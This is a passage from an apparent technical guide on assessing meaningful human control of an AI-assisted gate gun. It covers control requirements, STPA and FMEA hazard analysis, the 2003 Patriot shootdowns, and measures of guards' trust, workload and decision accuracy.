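| Freedom of choice | For every flagged car, the guard shall be able to hold fire, sound a warning, raise the barrier or fire, with no option preselected. | Testers stage situations that call for each of the four responses. Guards choose and complete the right one in 95% of them. |
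| Ability to affect the system | The gun shall stop firing within 0.5 seconds of a stop order or of losing its link to the guard. | On a firing range, testers give 100 stop orders and cut the link 100 times. The gun stops in time on every occasion. |
| Understanding of the situation | The display shall enable a guard to know whether anybody is in the line of fire, by day and by night. | Testers halt a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask who is in the line of fire. Guards are right 95% of the time in each light condition. |
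| Understanding of the system | The display shall enable a guard to recognise within 10 seconds that the AI is working from bad data. | Testers cover a camera or freeze its picture. Guards report the fault in time in 95% of trials. |
| Ability to predict | A trained guard shall be able to predict when the AI will fail to flag an attacker. | Guards see 40 scenes, some with fog or a lorry blocking the view, and predict whether the AI will flag the car. They are right about at least 36. |

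At least one test should require understanding, prediction, decision and action together, because the time allowance in the HFM-330 draft has to cover all four. When tested separately, a guard might know exactly who is in the line of fire after studying the screen for 6 seconds, and decide within 3 seconds when told not to worry about bystanders. That guard would pass both tests and still be unable to do the job.

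The requirements also change if the commander authorises automatic fire in advance. Boardman and McNeish list several reasons why nobody may be able to supervise a system in real time: an enemy jams the link, events move too fast, there are too many machines to watch, or the information is too complex to process. Prior control may then be the only option, but people have to think through the moral and legal contingencies beforehand. This makes the draft requirement about the likely future situation essential. To test it, evaluators could ask the commander each morning to forecast how many people will cross the target zone in each hour, and then count them. If the forecasts are often wrong, the commander does not know enough to authorise fire that far ahead.

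Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy requirements for human control. Their objection is fair if control means live supervision, which is close to their definition. It applies less to the NATO dimensions, under which limits set in advance count as a way of affecting the system. The obstacles on the road also give the guard more time without reducing the gun's capability.

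### What Kwik's five facets add for weapons

The NATO dimensions apply to any military AI, including software that plans deliveries. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked specifically at autonomous weapons. Kwik collected statements about human control that states, campaign groups, international organisations and scholars had made between 2013 and 2021, and sorted what they had in common into five facets:

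- **Awareness** means understanding the weapon, its surroundings and how each affects the other.
- **Weaponeering** is the military term for choosing the means to achieve an effect on a target. It includes the choice not to use this weapon at all.
- **Context control** means limiting what the weapon may do, where and for how long, or keeping a live link to it.
- **Predictability** means being able to foresee the effects.
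- **Accountability** means that somebody can fairly answer for them.

The facets form a sequence. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on it. Awareness and these limits together make the weapon's effects predictable, and accountability follows from all of these. Kwik therefore treats predictability and accountability as goals that people reach by getting the earlier facets right.

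The central figure is the person who decides to deploy the weapon, usually a commander. This is the most useful difference from the NATO list for an assessor, because a team that writes requirements only for the guard may forget that the commander also needs control. Kwik notes that commanders can adjust only what the designers made adjustable. If a commander needs a setting for hours of operation to use the gun lawfully and the gun doesn't have one, the commander has to reject it.

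The facets suggest at least four more requirements for RivalReveal:

- **Countermeasures.** Awareness includes knowing how an enemy might interfere with the weapon. The supplier shall report how often the AI fails when people deliberately try to fool it, and an independent team shall repeat the attempt.
- **A real alternative.** The base shall be able to defend the gate with the gun switched off. Without a barrier or some other defence, the commander's freedom to reject the gun exists only on paper. Guards can test this in an exercise.
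- **Enforced limits.** The gun shall not fire outside the zone and hours that the commander has set, whoever orders it to. Testers give forbidden orders and check that nothing happens.
- **A usable log.** The system shall record what the guard saw and when. An investigator who was not present shall be able to reconstruct a staged wrongful shot from the log alone.

Some of Kwik's sources hold that a person must always be able to intervene live, while others deny that this is a strict legal requirement. Kwik leaves the question open. A base doesn't need to settle it if a guard approves every shot, because the guard already has a live link. If the base wants automatic fire, its legal adviser should answer the question before anybody writes the specification.

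Scholars also disagree about how far one facet can make up for another. Kwik quotes two who say that full freedom to decide on a weapon's use may fully compensate for not understanding its possible effects. This seems too strong, because although the freedom protects people when the commander refuses to use the weapon, a commander who approves its use without understanding the effects is guessing. Kwik's own suggestion that tighter limits can make up for gaps in awareness is more plausible. For example, a commander who can't follow the AI's reasoning could allow the gun to fire only when the road is closed to civilians, which protects other drivers however the AI works. But Kwik also cites an earlier paper, written with a colleague, which argues that too little transparency would by itself rule out lawful use. One reviewer's only criticism in the published peer review of *A Practicable Operationalisation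 of Meaningful Human Control* was that the article possibly underestimates this "black box" problem.

### Who decides what is sufficient

The arithmetic for the gate can't show that 95% is enough. At that level, about one flagged attacker a year gets through because the guard was too slow. If the base would accept only about one every five years, the requirement becomes 99%, the guard needs 6.7 seconds, and the AI must flag cars at about 213 metres. Choosing between these figures means weighing deaths at the gate against money and the extra mistakes the AI may make at long range.

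Researchers have no agreed figures for human control. In its summary of a symposium on information warfare, NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) listed robust metrics for human control among the things still to be developed. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) combines five dimensions into a single weighted score: how well a state understands its system, how well it can predict, override and later audit it, and how much time it has to intervene. The paper reports that its search found no published weights for this set of dimensions.

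Requiring a minimum score on every dimension is safer than accepting a weapon on a weighted sum, even if the weights are good. With equal weights, a system that scores 0 for time and 1 on every other dimension gets 0.8, although the guard can do nothing. The paper sets its pass mark at the score of the weakest system that still meets two legal constraints. Any system below that mark breaks at least one constraint, but a system above it might too.

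The people who set the values for the gate should approve the minimums before testing starts. Otherwise the supplier will be tempted to propose whatever the system has already achieved. The record should include the reason for each minimum and the name of the person who approved it.

### Passing every line with only nominal control

Even with well-chosen thresholds, a supervisor may have control in name only. Kwik's sources give three reasons: not knowing the system, trusting it too much, and not knowing what is happening around it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, adds that time pressure and complexity may make military oversight "more formal than meaningful".

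A guard can meet the time requirement without ever looking at the car. If testers present 100 flags, half of them false, and the guard approves each one within a second, all 100 decisions are on time, but 50 of them would kill an innocent driver. Testers should therefore count only decisions that are both on time and correct. If 95% of decisions are on time and 90% of those are correct, the score is about 86%.

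This closes one loophole, but people also behave differently when they know somebody is testing them. In a trial, the guard expects an attack and concentrates. In service, about 98 of every 100 flags are false, and the guard may be tired, or afraid of what the commander will say about a missed attacker. A guard who expects a reprimand for holding fire isn't really free to choose among the four options, even though all of them are still on the screen.

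The assessor can look for this by running the system for a month with the gun disarmed and without telling the guards which flags are staged. The AI would flag about 102 cars, about 2 of them driven by attackers, so guards who are judging each flag themselves should approve only a few. If they approve 60, they are following the machine, and if they approve none, they may have stopped paying attention to it. The assessor should also ask guards privately what happened to the last person who overruled a flag.

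## Finding how the team can fail before it is tested

The acceptance tests for the gate cover only problems that already have a written requirement. The assessor should look for other problems before testing starts, while the design is still easy to change. The hardest to find are those in which someone dies even though the guard and the gun both do what they are supposed to.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes such a case. A navy pilot had instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot followed the plan and the software worked as its designers intended, so there was no broken part to repair.

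### Starting from the parts

Engineers often use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for faults. They list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, work out what would follow, and usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. For RivalReveal, the failures might include a fogged lens, a dropped video link and a jammed gun. FMEA suits hardware because engineers can often estimate from experience how frequently a gun jams.

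Leveson and Thomas object that this approach assumes the parts behave the same way together as they do separately. They also argue that people and software don't fail at random, so nobody can give them a failure rate the way they could for a valve. An FMEA of the navy aircraft would probably have included a missile that fails to launch, but not software that correctly chooses a better-placed missile.

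### Examining each exchange between person and machine

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look for failures in what people and machines pass to each other. "Left shifting" means doing work earlier in a project. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes.
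2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure types to each of these points.
4. Rewrite each relevant type as a specific failure of this system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The diagram gives the person and the machine separate loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, because they may work at very different speeds. Each arrow between the loops shows an exchange, running from an action in one to an observation in the other. At the gate, one arrow would run from "AI highlights a car" to "guard sees the highlight".

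Analysts then look at each arrow in two ways. They ask whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, under the headings use, misuse, abuse and disuse. These terms come from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in which misuse means relying on automation too much, disuse means relying on it too little, and abuse means automating a task without regard for the effect on people. Analysts also ask six questions about the machine's output, here with invented examples from the gate:

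| Property | Question | Possible failure at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | The AI misses more attackers at dusk. |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | The AI flags one make of van far more often than others. |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | The AI flags a car in a recording, but not when somebody replays it. |
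| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A shadow moves a score from 0.59 to 0.61, and "HOSTILE" appears. |
| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of doubtful data and report its confidence? | The screen shows the same word for 0.61 and 0.99. |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | In the first snow, the AI stops flagging anything. |

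In Larwood and colleagues' worked example, an AI recommends changes to an airport's runway schedule. They call this a command-and-control system, but it is civilian and invented. An incident in December 2023 inspired it, in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it earlier. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it into the schedule, and the controller can accept the AI's sequence or use their own.

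The analysis identifies three ways this exchange can fail. The recommended sequence may keep changing, the controller may not understand it, or the controller may take too long to understand it. Larwood and colleagues trace what happens when the controller doesn't understand it. At first, the only effect is that the AI saves no time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the AI, which is disuse, or accept its sequences without understanding them, which is misuse. The controller may fail to understand a sequence because, for example, the data are near the limits of what the AI was built for, or tiny changes in the data change the sequence.

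Tracing is the most valuable step here because it shows that one fault can produce opposite behaviours, disuse and misuse. Training that urged controllers to trust the AI more might reduce disuse but increase misuse. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning controllers when the AI nears its limits, training them to trust it to the right degree, and watching for unusual patterns in how often they accept its advice.

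They fill in only part of their table of failures and don't compare the results with those of another method, so the example shows how the analysis works but not how much it would find. They say the analysis isn't exhaustive and doesn't replace safety engineering or human-factors work. Another weakness is that the analysts examine only the arrows on the diagram. If the designers forgot to include an alert telling the guard that the gun has changed targets, there will be no arrow to examine.

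### Starting from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to finding missing exchanges, because analysts start with the harm and work out what control would prevent it. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. Second, they draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Third, they identify the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe. Fourth, they work out how those circumstances could arise.

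A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the guard's order to fire, these might be:

- **Not given.** An attacker is approaching and the line of fire is clear, but the guard doesn't order fire.
- **Given when it shouldn't be.** The guard orders fire while the screen highlights a different car from the one the guard has judged.
- **Given at the wrong time.** The guard orders fire after the last moment at which the gun could stop the car.
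- **Continued for the wrong length of time.** The guard keeps firing after the car has stopped and people are running to help.

Here is a complete branch of the analysis for the order that hits the wrong car:

| Part of the analysis | Entry for RivalReveal |
|---|---|
| Loss | Somebody who is not an attacker dies. |
| Hazard | The gun fires at a car that no guard has identified as an attacker. |
| Control action | The guard's order to fire |
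| Unsafe variant | The guard gives the order while the highlight is on a different car from the one the guard has judged. |
| Cause | The software highlights the flagged car with the highest score. Two vans have similar scores, and the highlight jumps from one to the other just before the guard presses the button. |
| New requirement | The highlight shall move to another car only when the guard moves it. If the system loses track of the highlighted car, it shall cancel any order to fire. |

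Suppose two flagged vans are on the screen, the highlight jumps between them at random about once every 10 seconds, and the guard presses the button half a second after last looking at the screen. The chance of a jump in that half-second is about 5%, so roughly 1 in 20 orders would go to the wrong van even though the camera, the AI, the gun and the guard were all working normally.

Asking the guard to confirm each order is one remedy, but if confirming takes one of the 5 seconds the guard has to decide, the share of decisions made in time falls from 95% to about 87%, using the decision times assumed earlier. Fixing the highlight in place takes no extra time, but it creates a new danger because the highlight could stay on a harmless van while an attacker approaches behind it. The analysts therefore have to reconsider the case where the guard gives no order, and perhaps require an alarm for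 every other flagged car.

They should keep this branch even if the base has a barrier that might stop the attacker. Leveson and Thomas insist on assuming the worst case, in which the safeguards also fail.

They report that in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus others, and cost less. This is encouraging, but Leveson developed the method, and the handbook refers readers to STPA workshops for the details. An independent comparison would be more convincing. Users told Thomas that the search for causes "feels ad-hoc". In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) reports that a more formal version often catches flaws nobody knew about, but has more rules and takes longer to teach. Thomas writes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that one aim of this version is to make the results depend less on who does the analysis.

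A base that has bought a finished gun can still use STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends using it early in a product's life but says it can also benefit systems already in use. For RivalReveal, a reasonable plan would be to use FMEA for the hardware and STPA for the whole arrangement. Analysts could use Larwood and colleagues' six questions to help them look for causes.

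### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

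The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and the missing identification reply. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit may not have displayed. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used.

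Nobody outside the battery was in a good position to correct the mistake. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

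This crew had 60 seconds to decide, compared with the 5 seconds the gate's guard would have, and could have held fire. They lacked the information to judge the computer's classification and had little reason to doubt it. An assessor who measured only their decision time would have missed this problem.

The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that its officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the battery's isolation and the planning of routes. A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful for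 preventing another accident, because repairing one transponder does not change the criteria, which could misidentify the next aircraft whose transponder fails.

A second shootdown suggests that better communications might not have been enough. In April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Adding supervisors helps only if they have an independent way of noticing the error.

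Analysts doing an FMEA of the Tornado might well have found the power failure, but they might have recorded its effect only as "no reply", because the missiles belonged to another country's army. For STPA, they would have needed a diagram that included the aircraft, the battery and the people who planned the routes. For the gate, the analysts should likewise include the drone, the neighbouring checkpoint and anyone else whose mistake could put an innocent car in front of the gun.

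### Planning aids

Some of the decisions that led to the Tornado's loss came before the flight. The inquiry found that the aircraft might have flown a different route if the procedures for returning to base had accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions. AI can now help people make such plans, which raises a less obvious problem for human control than an AI that aims a gun.

Suppose an AI planning aid offers the base commander three schedules for automatic fire. The commander studies them and picks the most cautious. None of the three closes the road to civilians during the hours of automatic fire, although that might be the best plan. All three also rely on traffic counts from before a market opened nearby. The commander made a real choice, but only among the options the AI provided. The guards then treat the schedule as the commander's considered judgement and see no reason to question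 it.

A planning aid also leaves more time for checking than a gun does, so these risks are easier to reduce. The base could require the commander to write down a plan before seeing the AI's, and the aid could list the assumptions that, if wrong, would change its recommendation. Somebody who knows the road should check those assumptions. These steps take effort, and a busy headquarters may have adopted the aid to avoid that effort.

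### Ranking what the search finds

The analyses may produce hundreds of possible failures, so the base has to decide which to deal with first. The DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, a voluntary guide from the US Department of Defense, scores each risk separately. Assessors sort risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. They then:

1. Rate the probability as very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (above 80%).
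2. Rate the consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme.
3. Read a score from a table that combines the two.
4. Choose whether to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, and score what remains.
5. Add up the remaining scores under each heading and compare them with limits that the decision-maker has set.

In the guide's example, a remedy that makes an extreme consequence very unlikely instead of likely reduces the score from 12 to 4.

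The likelihood bands are far too wide for a gun. Suppose guards wrongly approve 1 in 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 false flags a year. A wrongful shot is very unlikely for any one flag, so the risk per flag scores 4. But the chance of at least one wrongful shot in a year is about 70%, which counts as likely, so the risk per year scores 12. If guards wrongly approved 1 false flag in 10, the score per flag would still be 4, although the gun would shoot at about 120 innocent drivers a year.

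Adding up the scores also penalizes a team that searches harder, because it finds more risks and gets a worse total. For linked systems, the guide has assessors estimate how strongly one system influences the other, say 30%, and add that share of the first system's score to the second's. If the base connects its drone to the gun, this would add part of the score for the drone's known risks to the gun's score. It would not reveal that the guard might mistake one copied flag for two independent ones, unless somebody had already listed that failure. The DoD warns that its questions are not a test for deciding whether to field a system.

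Panwar (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, ranks whole classes of system instead of individual failures. Five properties determine a weapon's class:

- whether it works as a single platform, a network or a swarm;
- how autonomous it is, and whether it continues to learn in service;
- whether it is non-lethal, lethal or specifically seeks out people;
- whether it is purely defensive;
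- whether it is nuclear.

These allow 108 combinations, which Panwar reduces to ten classes and assigns to three levels of risk: unacceptable, high and medium. Two lower levels cover decision aids. Aids that suggest attacks, for instance, must earn commanders' trust, while logistics software poses negligible risk. The model is meant to match precautions to risk and help states agree on which weapons to ban, so Panwar deliberately leaves out much of the detail that matters at any particular site.

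If the guard approves every shot, RivalReveal is semi-autonomous and its risk is medium. If the guard can only veto shots, Panwar would call it fully autonomous, but its risk would still be medium because it is purely defensive. Yet in the earlier calculation, a distracted guard caused no wrongful shots under the approval pattern and two a month under the veto pattern. An assessor could also raise the risk level to unacceptable after deciding that the veto version targets drivers rather than cars.

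Panwar rates defensive weapons as less risky partly because armed forces would mostly use them over their own territory, where they expect little unintended harm to civilians. This is a poor assumption for a gate where nearly all the traffic is civilian. The model also doesn't account for the crew's training or the quality of the display, and Panwar acknowledges that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks.

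Both schemes can help a base or a ministry decide where to look more closely. For a failure that could kill someone, the assessor should also record how many people it might harm in a year, how uncertain that estimate is, and whether anyone could notice the failure in time.

### Failures that nobody imagines

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete. Even if they are right, analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which an action would be unsafe, and no procedure can supply all of those. The circumstances can be strange. In one case from their handbook, a car rental company in Washington State installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device disabled them, and the ferries couldn't unload them until tow trucks arrived.

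Who takes part therefore matters as much as the method. A guard from another base may remember an accident that the engineers have never heard of, and a local driver may point out that wedding parties drive past the gate fast, honking their horns.

The base can also roughly estimate how many failures it has missed by having two groups search separately. Suppose the first group finds 20 failures, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's failures, so if it also found half of all failures, there are 30 in total. Together the groups have found 25, which would leave about 5 undiscovered.

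This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. But teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the real number is probably higher than 5.

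## Measuring the team: measures, test design and sample size

A search for failures can show what could go wrong at the gate, but not how often it will. To find that out, somebody has to test trained guards with the gun. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) points out that testers have traditionally concentrated on the machine's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits in with its operators. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) adds that many systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers rarely check that people do. Testers also tend to overlook cases where a person overrules a machine that was right.

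A short formula covers both problems. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and o the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrules. Then:

Team accuracy = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

Helmer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is 95% reliable but whose errors people struggle to fix. It may do worse in practice than a 90% reliable AI that works well with its users. With invented values for c and o:

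- The 95% AI, if people correct 20% of its errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct outputs: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.91
- The 90% AI, if people correct 80% of its errors and wrongly overrule 1% of its correct outputs: 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.97

A bench test provides only a. Helmer and colleagues describe capturing this trade-off as an open problem.

### What to record at the gate

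The mission outcome matters most: how many attackers the team stops, and how many innocent drivers and bystanders it hits. But if a guard shoots at the wrong van in a trial, the count alone won't reveal whether the guard misread the screen, ran out of time or simply believed the flag. Testers therefore record several other things as well:

| Measure | How a tester could obtain it | Is it self-report? |
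|---|---|---|
| Mission outcome | Count hits and misses in staged approaches with the gun disarmed. | No |
| Decision time | Log the time between the flag and the guard's order. | No |
| Situation awareness | Freeze the exercise and ask about the scene. | No, because the tester checks the answers |
| Workload | Give the guard a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX. | Yes |
| Trust | Ask how often the guard expects the AI to be right. | Yes |
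| Reliance | Compare the guard's orders with the AI's correct and incorrect outputs. | No |

Decision time is more informative if the tester splits it into steps. For example, if an eye tracker shows that guards spend 3 of their 5 seconds finding the flagged car on the screen, a better display would help them more than another week of training.

The freeze-and-ask method, already part of the acceptance tests for the gate, is usually called SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique). Mica Endsley developed it to test three levels of awareness. At the gate, the guard might have to say where the cyclist is (perception), which of two cars is more dangerous (comprehension) and who will be in the line of fire 3 seconds from now (projection). A guard could get the first two right and still shoot a cyclist who was about to cross the line of fire. The main drawback is that guards soon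 learn what the tester asks about and start watching for cyclists more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift. Testers should therefore vary the questions and include runs without a freeze.

NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, asks people to rate six sources of workload from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the six in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the number of times a person chooses each source gives it a weight out of 15. One guard's answers might look like this:

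| Source | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 95 | 5 | 475 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The total is 1,045, and dividing by 15 gives an overall workload of about 70. There is no agreed score at which workload becomes dangerous, so the figure is most useful for comparing two displays or two ways of dividing the work. Testers should keep the separate ratings too, because an overall 70 does not show the 95 for time pressure.

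### How self-reports mislead

Guards fill in the questionnaire afterwards, from memory. A guard who never noticed the pedestrian will probably remember the shift as easy. Another may play down the strain because a sergeant will read the form, and one who likes the new gun may rate everything about it favourably. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore calls for more than questionnaires about users' impressions.

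A tester can check reported workload against behaviour, for example by having the guard press a pedal whenever a small lamp lights up. Slower presses indicate less spare attention. If the guard reports an easy session but keeps missing the lamp, the missed responses are better evidence of workload than the report. Self-reports are still useful, because no instrument can detect that a guard approved a shot out of fear of a reprimand.

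### Trust, reliability and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and it is well calibrated if it matches how reliable the AI is. To measure calibration, a tester can ask the guard how many of the next 100 flagged cars will be attackers and compare the answer with the true number.

Suppose the supplier has improved the AI since the earlier calculations, so that it now flags 99% of attackers and only 0.5% of other cars. In a month with 10,000 vehicles:

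- Correct flags: 99% of 2 is about 2.
- False flags: 0.5% of 9,998 is about 50.

About 50 of the 52 alarms are therefore false, and a flagged car has only a 4% chance of being an attacker. The supplier can truthfully advertise the AI as more than 99% accurate, but a guard who concludes that 99 of the next 100 flagged cars will be attackers overestimates the share by 95 percentage points. Testers should repeat the question for fog and darkness, since a guard may trust the AI the right amount on average but far too much on a foggy night.

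Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and a high score for it can also mislead. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose a metric for Pentagon test teams that uses checklists to score how a project developed its AI, including whether end users helped write the requirements. The score can help testers decide what to examine, but it does not measure whether a guard notices a false flag. The definition of trustworthiness they quote concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so a gun could satisfy it and still flag the wrong cars.

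Reliance is what the guard actually does with the AI's output. It takes two numbers to describe:

- Correct acceptance = correct AI outputs that the guard follows / all correct AI outputs
- Correct rejection = wrong AI outputs that the guard overrules / all wrong AI outputs

These are 1 − o and c in the formula for team accuracy. A single score for good decisions would be dangerous here, because a guard who rejects every alarm is right on 50 of the 52 alarms, or 96%, but lets every attacker through.

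Guards may also differ in two ways that these rates mix together: how well they can tell attackers from other drivers, and how ready they are to shoot. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of attackers approved) − z(share of false flags approved)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A guard who approves 95% of attackers and 10% of false flags has a d′ of 1.64 + 1.28, or about 2.9. A guard who approves 99% of attackers and 27% of false flags also has a d′ of about 2.9. Both guards distinguish attackers from false flags equally well, but the second needs less evidence to fire. The base should correct that with clearer instructions, based on the break-even probability and the legal minimum. A sharper camera could raise d′ for both guards.

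Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter version in 2023, in which people answer once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. The tester counts how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. This distinguishes a guard who followed the AI from one who would have made the same choice anyway. Nobody can answer twice in 5 seconds, so at the gate this test would only work with slowed-down recordings.

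### When there are several operators

A larger base might have two guards and two guns, and each guard could score well while the pair performs badly. In *Team Metrics*, a study from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR of several operators controlling several drones, van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues (2024) call for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness. They want these to cover all the people and machines involved, so that the team uses its resources well and people keep adequate oversight.

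For two guards, such measures might be:

- **Teaming:** how often a guard passes on something the other needs to know, and how quickly.
- **Coordination:** the share of flagged cars that exactly one guard deals with.
- **Readiness:** how long a guard needs to take over the other's gun.

Suppose testers stage 40 flags, each for a different car. In 34 cases, only one guard deals with the car. In 4, both guards aim at the same car, and in 2, each guard assumes the other is dealing with it, so neither does. The guards' individual scores wouldn't show the problem with those last 2 cars, because neither guard made a decision about them.

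### How mature the measures are

The Department of Defense admits in its September 2025 guidebook that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It says that existing measures rely on single-use test cases, which don't show how people and machines perform as partners, and that reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so it would not cover the planning aid that offers the base commander a schedule for automatic fire. The department's earlier guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025), does include human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the things to test.

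Human-centred testing has no settled definition. At a conference session in Seoul that Helmer and colleagues report on, over half the audience agreed that it means testing AI with human operators in the intended setting, but more people disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance.

An April 2024 US framework for human-systems testing lists 13 concepts. A long list makes testers less likely to overlook something, but using more measures also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a tester compares two equally good displays on 13 independent measures and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each. The chance that at least one measure will show a difference is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Before collecting any data, the tester should therefore choose the one or two measures that will decide which display is better, and treat results on the others as only suggestive.

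A standard could eventually help. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an American professional body, has had a working group on testing human-AI systems since October 2024. HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) gives testers three things to consider:

- whether people can work with the AI to achieve their goals;
- whether they notice and react properly when the AI is wrong;
- whether the AI's presence changes their own performance in ways nobody intended.

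The standard will offer guidance for industry and cover the whole lifecycle. It will not cover tests of the AI alone, software security or legal compliance. The 12-member working group was still preparing an outline when HFES invited organisations to sign up as reviewers by 4 September 2025. In May 2026, HFES's *Technical Standards* still listed the human-AI standard only as a proposal. ISO is developing a related document, *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*. For now, a base can use the three HFES questions but can't require a supplier to comply with the standard.

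### Comparing the guard, the AI and the team

The basic experiment has guards alone, the AI alone and the two together deal with the same set of approaching cars. Without the guards-alone condition, nobody can tell whether the AI has helped. The AI-alone condition shows whether the guard adds anything. Here are some invented results, scaled to a month at the gate:

| | Attackers missed | Innocent drivers shot at |
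|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.6 | 1 |
| AI alone, firing at every flag | 0.02 | 50 |
| Guard and AI together | 0.12 | 5 |

The team misses far fewer attackers than the guard alone but shoots at five times as many innocent drivers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight each error gets. If a missed attack counts as 10 and a wrongful shot as 2, the monthly harm is 8 for the guard alone and about 11 for the team, so adding the AI makes things worse. If a missed attack counts as 20, the harm is 14 for the guard alone and about 12 for the team, so adding the AI reduces it. The people responsible for the weights should set them before anyone sees the results. Neither arrangement would be good enough to use here, though, because even the guard alone would shoot at 12 innocent drivers a year.

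Guards will remember a recording they have already watched, so testers can divide the cars into two equally difficult sets and have each guard judge one set with the AI and the other alone. Half the guards should use the AI with the first set and half with the second. Testers should also vary the order, because guards improve with practice and tire towards the end. Repeating the guards-alone test after the gun has been in service for some months would show whether the guards' own skill has faded.

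### Making the test realistic

The participants should be trained guards rather than the project's own engineers, who know where the AI is weak and will check it in the right places. Helmer and colleagues expect at best tens of test participants for most systems, so a project may be tempted to use its engineers to enlarge the sample.

Testers also have to plant AI errors. At the assumed rate, the AI misses about one attacker every four years, so no exercise of reasonable length would include a natural miss. A planted miss shows whether guards still watch cars the AI hasn't flagged. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, which developers can find in its bench tests. An error no real system would make, such as a flag on an empty road, would be too easy to catch.

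The test has to run in real time, including on night shifts and when several cars arrive together. The Department of Defense advises testers to allow for stress, workload and fatigue, and warns that people's responses in a test may not carry over to stressful conditions.

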